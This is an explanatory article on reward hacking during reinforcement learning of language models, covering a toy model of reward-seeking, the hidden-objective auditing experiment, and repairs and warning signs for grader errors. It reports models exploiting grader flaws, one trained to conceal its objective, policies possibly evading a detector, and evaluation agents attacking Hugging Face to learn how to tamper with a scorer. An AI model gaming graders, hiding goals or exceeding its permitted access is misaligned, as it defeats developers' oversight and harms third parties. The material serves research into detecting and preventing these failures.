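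In a single environment, reward-seeking can beat local skill in two ways. It may start with a higher reward while local skill improves too slowly to catch up, or it may start with no advantage but improve fast enough to pull ahead. Both skills can in principle reach a perfect score, so a policy never needs to reason about reward.

The model then adds *transfer*, where learning in one environment changes behaviour in others. Suppose there are $N$ identical environments, and an update in one has a fraction $c$ of its effect in each of the others. If these effects are additive, learnability is multiplied by $1+(N-1)c$. The tendency to reason about reward, the skill at doing so and the local skill can each have a different $c$. If reward-seeking transfers well and local skill hardly transfers, adding environments speeds up the learning of reward-seeking but barely speeds up the learning of local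 skill.

For an invented example, let reward-seeking rollouts make up 0.1% of the total and earn 0.6 on average, a figure we hold fixed for simplicity. Other rollouts start at 0.2 and improve with $\alpha_L = 1$. The tendency to reason about reward transfers completely and has $\alpha_p = 1$, while local skill doesn't transfer. As long as $p$ is small, the first equation reduces to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{1}{p}\right) \approx -N(s_R-s_L)$$

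The skill gap, summed over the time local skill takes to reach 0.6, is about 1.86. So $1/p$ falls by about $1.86N$ from its starting value of 1,000 before the advantage disappears.

| Environments | Starting share of reward-seeking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | Stays at 0.1%, then declines |
| 100 | 0.1% | Peaks at about 0.12%, then declines |
| About 540 | 0.1% | Begins to take over |
| About 5,400 | 0.01% | Begins to take over |

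The number of environments needed is inversely proportional to the starting share, which gives a straight line on a log-log plot. *Physics of RL* reports a roughly straight line in its simulations. It also simulated up to 10,000 environments that differed from one another and found the same general pattern, as long as reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skill.

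The direction of the effect is more robust than its size, so we shouldn't take the number 540 literally. Four environments would be enough if the share of reward-seeking followed the plain growth equation, without the factor that slows down rare behaviours, and local skill improved on the same schedule.

### How grader errors enter the model

*Physics of RL* doesn't model grader errors separately, but they can change both the skill gap and how well local skill transfers.

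Suppose a developer trains a policy on 50 environments. If every grader accepts any output containing "Certainly", the policy can learn to include that word and succeed everywhere. This is a local skill, and reasoning about the grader adds nothing to it. Now suppose each grader has a different error. A habit learned in one environment is useless in the other 49, so a policy that relies on habits has to discover each exploit separately. A policy that examines how each grader works could find many of them with the same method. A variety of exploitable errors therefore favours reward-seeking in a way that many environments sharing one error do not.

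The policy must also be able to infer the errors. Training can teach a policy to write "Certainly" by trial and error, but the policy can't work out by reasoning that a judge gives higher scores to the word unless it has some information about the judge. If the tests are in a visible file, however, the policy can read them and see what they fail to check. When two errors have the same exploitable margin and are equally easy to learn as habits, reasoning about the grader would give an advantage only for the error that the policy can infer.

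A model could have exploited many of the errors in Zhang's leaky test suites with a general strategy of looking for gaps in tests. But the small models may rarely or never have tried this strategy, and they may have been too weak to gain much from it.

An accurate grader can also create a skill gap. If a task description is vague about the required format, thinking about what the grader will check may help the policy produce a correct answer in the right form. Training then strengthens attention to the grader, even though the grader makes no error and the exploitable margin is zero. This is a problem for the claim that only the exploitable margin creates pressure to target the grader, because the margin compares exploits with honest work and reward-seeking reasoning can improve both.

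### What the model leaves out

The essay lists many simplifications it makes. Real rollouts don't divide neatly into two types, and what a policy learns in rollouts without reward-seeking reasoning presumably also improves its rollouts with that reasoning. For example, a policy that learns to program can use that skill whether or not it is thinking about reward. The essay notes that including this one-way benefit would make reward-seeking more likely to win.

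A commenter on *Physics of RL* objected that the model ignores the resources each skill uses. Reward-seeking might use few, because a single skill could replace many local ones. But it might instead add a step of reasoning on top of the local skill that solves the task, in which case training should favour improving the local skill directly. A penalty for long answers would have a similar effect. If both skills are nearly perfect and the extra reasoning lowers reward by 0.02, the skill gap becomes −0.02 and reward-seeking slowly declines. However, if reward-seeking has already taken over, lock-in may keep it in place.

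The same reader pointed out that a skill can transfer without being reward-seeking. Arithmetic, for example, transfers to many tasks and has nothing to do with the grader. The model's most striking results assume that local skills hardly transfer, but for a language model, reading instructions carefully and checking its work are useful almost everywhere. If such honest skills transfer as well as reward-seeking does, adding environments gives reward-seeking less of an advantage, or none.

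Another discussion concerned what counts as reward-seeking. The essay distinguishes a policy that takes highly rewarded actions from one that thinks about the grading process and optimises for that. A commenter replied that this combines two separate questions: whether the AI plans ahead, and whether it treats the grading process as something it can change. For example, an AI could plan to raise a user's step count by harmful means while treating the formula that rewards steps as fixed, and another could stumble on ways to alter its reward without planning. The essay's definition deliberately doesn't specify which aspect of the grading process the AI thinks about, or whether the resulting behaviour is good or bad.

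To show that a model aims at the grader, an experiment has to measure what the model does when the grader changes. Learning many rewarded behaviours shows only that training worked.

### Evidence from a model trained to please reward models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective so that other researchers could practise finding it. The objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models rate highly, even when it knew that users wouldn't want it.

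The researchers invented 52 reward-model errors, which they called biases. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic articles, memos and paper abstracts that described these biases as real. They then fine-tuned it on examples that exploited 47 of the biases, and trained it by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had the same 47. Exploiting the other five did not change the simulated reward model's scores.

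The model learned to exploit the 47 biases, but it also began exploiting the five that training had never rewarded, such as a supposed preference for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself. The researchers repeated the experiment with two other sets of five held-out biases and got similar results.

Marks and colleagues also gave the model news articles, one of which described a new bias, and asked about a different article. The model often applied the new bias in its answer. To check that it hadn't just become suggestible, they compared how often it did this with how often it applied the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians and academic reviewers, after reading articles about them. The difference was near zero before the model learned to exploit biases and rose during that training.

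Investigators can't predict every exploit from the extra reward it earns. The five held-out biases earned none during reinforcement learning, but the policy came to exploit them anyway, apparently because training on the other 47 strengthened a general tendency that covered them all.

The conditions closely match those that favour a general strategy in the toy model, since there were many different errors and the model had information that linked them. When the synthetic documents were left out but the rest of the training was kept, the model showed much less of the general behaviour. Rewarding 47 exploits was therefore not enough to produce the same result without knowledge of what they had in common. The model still learned the objective without fine-tuning on examples, although the examples helped it try the relevant behaviours during reinforcement learning.

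The experiment also shows how hard it is to identify a motive from behaviour. One team of auditors, which could only talk to the model, failed to find the objective after more than 70 researcher-hours. The team noticed some odd habits but couldn't rule out that developers had trained each one directly. Three teams with access to the training data succeeded by finding the synthetic documents. However, the researchers had trained the model to hide its objective, so the task was harder than it might be with a model that had developed such an objective by accident.

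The main limitation is that Marks and colleagues created this objective deliberately, so they showed that a model can learn it, but not how often ordinary training produces it. They also defined an objective by consistent behaviour across many settings, so a model can have this one without reasoning explicitly about reward models each time.

### Evidence from less deliberate cases

Some evidence suggests that models can also come to attend to the grader without such a recipe. *Physics of RL* cites reward-seeking reasoning that emerged naturally in earlier work by its author and colleagues. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that learned reward hacking led to broader misalignment. Their result is only indirect evidence about targeting the grader, because a model can become misaligned in many ways without trying to work out what its grader rewards.

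In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents seemed more interested in understanding how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked than in stealing answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that the most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. Other agents wanted solutions to specific tasks, or shared infrastructure and credentials.

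The agents' behavior looks much more like reasoning about a grader than like a habit. They formed beliefs, some of them wrong, about how the grader would judge them, and planned around those beliefs. A habit that triggers a known error wouldn't require investigating the grader.

The evaluation's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given such tasks. An honest attempt at an impossible task gets no credit, so any exploit that fooled the scorer would have scored higher. The agents in this incident may behave differently when honest work can succeed.

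We also can't infer from the incident how training produced the behaviour. It happened during an evaluation, and Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to leave the training history out of their investigation. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, found that those agents often made mistakes, and couldn't check everything by hand. An agent's stated reasons also leave its motives unclear. An agent that writes about passing the scorer may want a high score for its own sake, or may treat the score as what it means to finish the task.

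None of these studies measured the exploitable margin, so they can't show whether a larger margin makes a policy more likely to target its grader. *Physics of RL* proposes a more controlled experiment, in which researchers would fine-tune a small language model to sometimes reason about reward, measure the skill gap and transfer, and then train the model on one environment or several. They could extend this by varying the number of different grader errors while keeping the average margin the same, then testing each trained policy on errors that were not in its training. If policies trained on more kinds of error exploited the new ones more often, the variety of errors would matter independently of the margin.

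## Choosing a repair and watching the training run

Most repairs for grader error change either how often an error occurs, how much reward it gives the policy, or how easily the policy can learn it. A repair that changes the wrong property can leave the problem in place, so developers need to diagnose the error first. If they find several errors, they also have to decide which to repair first, and ranking them by error rate can produce the opposite order from ranking them by exploitable margin.

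### Three errors, two rankings

In a made-up example, a policy answers half of its questions correctly, and an audit finds three errors in the grader. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each error as if it were the only one.

In the first, the grader flips 20% of its verdicts at random. In the second, it gives full reward to any output that ends with a certain sentence, which the policy writes in 0.5% of its outputs. In the third, the answer keys are wrong on 8% of the questions, so on those the grader rejects every right answer and accepts one particular wrong answer, which the policy gives a quarter of the time.

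| Error | Outputs misgraded | Behaviour relying on the error | Honest attempt | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20% | 0.20 (always answer wrongly) | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Closing sentence | 0.25% | 1.00 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| Wrong answer keys | 6% | 1.00 (on those questions) | 0.25 (on those questions) | +0.75 there, +0.06 averaged over all questions |

Developers who rank these errors by rate will start with the random flips, perhaps by paying for a more reliable grader. They may never get to the error caused by the closing sentence, which affects one output in 400.

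Ranking the errors by margin reverses the order. The closing sentence comes first because it works on every question and the policy already writes it in about one of the 256 rollouts in each step. The wrong answer keys have a larger margin on the questions they affect, but the policy would have to learn a different wrong answer for each question. The random flips have no margin, and their main effect is to slow learning.

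The margin shows what developers should fix before training starts, but it doesn't measure all the damage. The random flips leave Youden's J at only 0.6, which could lower accuracy by several points in a short run, and the policy learns some wrong answers from the wrong keys. The ranking also depends on the policy. If it never wrote the closing sentence, developers could fix that error later.

### Correcting for known error rates

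Developers can compensate for random errors without changing the grader. Since the expected score is $\rho^+ + J\,r^*$, solving for $r^*$ gives the *backward correction* of Cai and colleagues:

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, an accepted output gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A right answer averages $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14$, which is 1, and a wrong answer averages 0, as they would with an error-free grader.

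The formula replaces every acceptance with one number and every rejection with another. This gives the right average for each output only if all wrong outputs are equally likely to pass and all right outputs are equally likely to fail. The closing sentence breaks that assumption, because a wrong output always passes if it includes the sentence and always fails otherwise. After the correction, a wrong output with the sentence still gets a higher reward than one without it, and if the estimated J is 0.7, the difference grows from 1 to 1.43.

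GRPO's normalisation removes any constant shift or scaling of the rewards, so it would cancel the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore pass the corrected value directly to the policy update. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate, which fits the earlier result that random errors only rescale the signal.

Dividing by J also magnifies noise. When J is 0.1, the correction multiplies every difference in reward by ten. Cai and colleagues' *forward correction* avoids the division. It gives accepted outputs a weight of $\rho^-$ and rejected outputs a weight of $\rho^- - 1$, so the average weight is 0 for right answers and −J for wrong ones. It requires only the false-negative rate, and in their tests it was less sensitive to errors in estimating that rate.

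The forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points above uncorrected training, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. This test used a real rule-based checker, with a small model re-checking some of its rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics with a similar correction for reward models.

Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on format. The false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, and the false-positive rate was 20% for all of them. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. The corrections can therefore work despite some violations of their assumption. But because false positives didn't depend on format, the policy couldn't learn to get wrong answers accepted by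 choosing a particular format. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested either correction against an exploitable false positive. The forward correction had already failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys.

### Repairing labels, tests and judges

The only remedy Gupta and Joshi found for wrong answer keys was to check the keys again. Test suites need a similar repair, and sampling can show where to start. Zhang's audit checked 16 programs per task against a larger set of tests, and the results predicted where training would reward false positives.

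By Zhang's count, repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would remove about half of the rewarded false positives. Some of those 18 rank high because the larger test set wrongly rejects correct programs, so a developer has to check both the suite and the larger set.

A clean result from 16 samples is weak evidence, especially on hard tasks. If only four programs pass the original tests and all four also pass the larger set, up to 60% of passing programs could still be wrong. Programs sampled during training exposed leaks in 74 tasks that the first audit had marked as clean.

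Replacing a test suite can also create new errors. When Zhang trained policies with only the additional tests, 1.4% of the rewarded programs failed the original tests, so using both sets would have been stricter. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution.

To reduce false negatives, developers can have a second model re-check rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that one such system added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each step 6% slower. More accurate grading doesn't always improve the trained policy much, though. Another checker was far more accurate than math-verify on a fixed test set but improved it by only 0.8 points.

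When a judge model wrongly accepts particular strings, developers can train it to reject them. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this retraining cut the average number of false positives in a run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judges. A new search still found similar strings that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

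Developers can also make an exploit harder to learn by removing it from the fine-tuning examples. The policy then produces fewer outputs that trigger the grader's error when reinforcement learning begins. Gupta and Joshi report that selecting examples by true reward, instead of the flawed grader's reward, eliminated exploitation that a policy would otherwise have inherited.

### Alternating with a trusted grader

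If a trustworthy grader exists but costs too much to use at every step, developers can use it at some steps and the cheap grader at the rest. Egashira and colleagues found that using an exact grader at one step in ten was enough to turn plateaus into delays. Once every output contains the trigger, the cheap grader accepts everything, so the policy can learn nothing from it. All of the learning signal then comes from the exact grader, which rewards only correct arithmetic.

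Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using an exact grader every other step. If the exact grader is used only one step in ten, honest attempts have to succeed more than 90% of the time to get more reward than the exploit. Using it every other step lowers that threshold to 50%, which a policy starting at a 20% success rate can reach much sooner.

Most of these policies still used the trigger at the end, alongside correct work. If developers then stopped using the exact grader, nothing in the reward would keep the arithmetic accurate.

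### Varying the criteria

Open-ended tasks often have no exact grader, so a judge model scores each response against a rubric. Some criteria, such as "well-organized", recur in many rubrics, and a policy can learn a template that satisfies them wherever they appear. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly leaves out some of the criteria at each training step. The judge scores all rollouts for the same question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

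They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions with a cheap judge, and every 20 steps a stronger judge scored the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. In the medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%.

Dropping about half of the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600 by 2 points on the medical questions and 7 on the scientific ones. Dropout hardly changed the peak scores and mainly slowed the decline afterwards. On the scientific questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropout rates of 30% to 50% worked best in the medical tests, and at 60% the model did slightly worse than with no dropout.

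Dropout may work because it gives a less reliable signal to responses that depend on one criterion. Before normalisation, dropping each criterion with probability $f$ multiplies every expected advantage by $1-f$, whether it comes from an exploit or from honest work, but the noise differs. Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 1, one from a single criterion and the other spread evenly over ten. When $f$ is 0.5, the first advantage becomes either 0 or 1, while the second usually stays near 0.5. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism, and each condition had only one run.

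Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a unit, which improved the results further.

### Penalising or screening suspected exploits

Developers who know what an exploit looks like can run a detector for it during training. They can then subtract a penalty from the reward of flagged outputs or exclude those outputs from the update.

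*Steering RL Training* compares the two approaches on LeetCode problems where Qwen3-4B could overwrite the function that tested its code. The untrained model overwrote the function, or tried to, in 0.09% of responses. After 200 training steps with no intervention, it exploited the loophole in about 79% of test responses.

A perfect detector nearly eliminated the exploit, with a rate of about 0% under penalties and 0.9% under screening. The policies also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, which the researchers can't yet explain. Some exploitation remained under screening because the policy still earned reward for correct programs that also overwrote the test function, and these programs kept becoming more common.

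Less accurate detectors gave mixed results. The researchers made one that was 90% accurate by flipping a tenth of the perfect detector's verdicts, and used a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution. One of the three runs still learned the exploit. They attribute this to a penalty that was too small, which we can express as a margin. Let honest attempts succeed with probability $s$, let the detector catch a share $d$ of exploits and wrongly flag a share $f$ of honest attempts, and let the penalty be $c$. If a successful exploit and a correct solution both earn 1, then

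$$M = (1-cd)-(s-cf) = 1-s-c(d-f)$$

If honest attempts succeed 15% of the time and the penalty is 1, a 90% accurate detector leaves a margin of +0.05. A penalty above about 1.06 would make it negative.

This calculation doesn't explain all the results. A 70% accurate detector would leave a much larger margin of +0.45, yet no penalty run with that detector exceeded 20% exploitation. The exploit was very rare at first, so training may not have had time to reinforce it. With three runs per setting, chance may also have contributed.

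Overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well a detector prevented exploitation. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was 80% accurate during training, but policies penalised using it hardly ever used the exploit. A judge model was right about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of exploits, and penalties based on it gave some protection.

False alarms make the policy worse at programming. Penalties discourage good code that the detector wrongly flags, and screening throws it away. Final coding performance rose with the detector's accuracy under both methods. At the same accuracy, screening reduced performance slightly less than penalties did, but it was worse at preventing exploitation, which exceeded 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run. When a detector flags too much, the few exploits it misses make up a larger share of the remaining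 outputs and have more influence on the update.

A detector that changes the reward becomes part of the grader, so the policy may be able to exploit its mistakes. In runs where the policy learned the exploit, detector accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. In one of them, responses grew unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long responses. The policy learned the exploit in too few runs to establish that it was learning to evade the detector.

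*Steering RL Training* also tested *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable and removing that instruction afterwards. Some policies then rarely used the exploit, but others had learned it almost completely.

### Warning signs and how they mislead

The most useful warning sign is a growing gap between the grader's score and a trusted score on fresh questions. Fresh questions matter because an inflated score on the training questions may not mean the policy has become worse. Zhang's leaky tests inflated training reward by more than 8 points, but performance on other tasks hardly fell.

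The gap can also change when no exploit is spreading. If a policy is right with probability $p$ and errors are random, the grader's average score exceeds the true one by

$$(1-p)\rho^+ - p\rho^-$$

With both error rates at 20%, the gap falls from +0.12 to −0.12 as accuracy rises from 20% to 80%. At 50% accuracy the gap is zero, even though a fifth of the verdicts are wrong. Yang and colleagues saw a more worrying pattern, in which the grader's score rises while the trusted score falls, and a constant bias in either judge can't produce that.

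But the policy may fool the trusted grader too, and then the gap would look small. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained against reasoning judges that also learned to fool the stronger judge used to check them, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Stronger policies may make this more likely. In an exploratory test by Zhang, DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried to tell false positives from correct code by reading programs without running them. Its AUROC was 0.894 on programs from a small model and 0.617 on programs it had written itself. The two sets contained different programs, so this isn't a controlled comparison. It is still a reason to have people read some of the outputs or to add a different kind of check.

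Measuring the false-positive rate on the policy's current outputs can reveal a learned trigger more directly. A rise from 5% to 60% means that the policy's wrong outputs have changed in a way that makes the grader accept them more often. The damage may still be small, as in the alternation runs, where the rate reached 100% while the arithmetic kept improving. The estimate also becomes less precise as the policy improves, because fewer outputs are wrong. If 95% of outputs are right, a sample of 200 contains about ten wrong ones.

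Sudden saturation, when nearly every output earns full reward, is the easiest sign to monitor because it needs no trusted grader. It can mean that the policy has found a trigger or that it has mastered an easy set of questions, and checking a small sample with a trusted grader can distinguish the two. The absence of saturation is only weak evidence that the policy has not found a trigger, since a trigger that earns reward only some of the time can spread without bringing the average reward close to 1.

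Developers sometimes also track *entropy*, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are. In Yang and colleagues' runs without dropout, entropy was lower late in training, when responses had turned into templates. But Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy as a sign of a healthy run.

### What a study should report

Gupta and Joshi found no repair shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven of the studies they reviewed tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each used one task or a few models. Developers may therefore need to combine several repairs, and should test them together, because correcting for random errors can increase the reward gap that an exploit creates.

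Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol to make results comparable. Researchers should first state the grader's exact version and settings, because two configurations of the same checking library disagreed on 49.9% of equivalent answers in one audit. They should then give the false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, with a confidence interval if they combine the rates into J. They should also test separately whether each kind of error follows a pattern, and try to fool any judge model.

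For the training run, the protocol is to report an oracle reward beside the grader reward, results from several random seeds, and both the best and the final version of the policy. Reporting only the best version would hide a later collapse. The protocol also includes success rates with several attempts as well as one, since wrong answer keys most clearly hurt the rates with several attempts.

The evaluation should cover more than one family of models and include control runs that reward outputs at random or only for their format. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. A repair tested only on that model could therefore appear to work even if the grader hardly mattered. Researchers should also audit their answer keys and release the grader's individual verdicts, so that others can look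 for patterns the original study didn't test.
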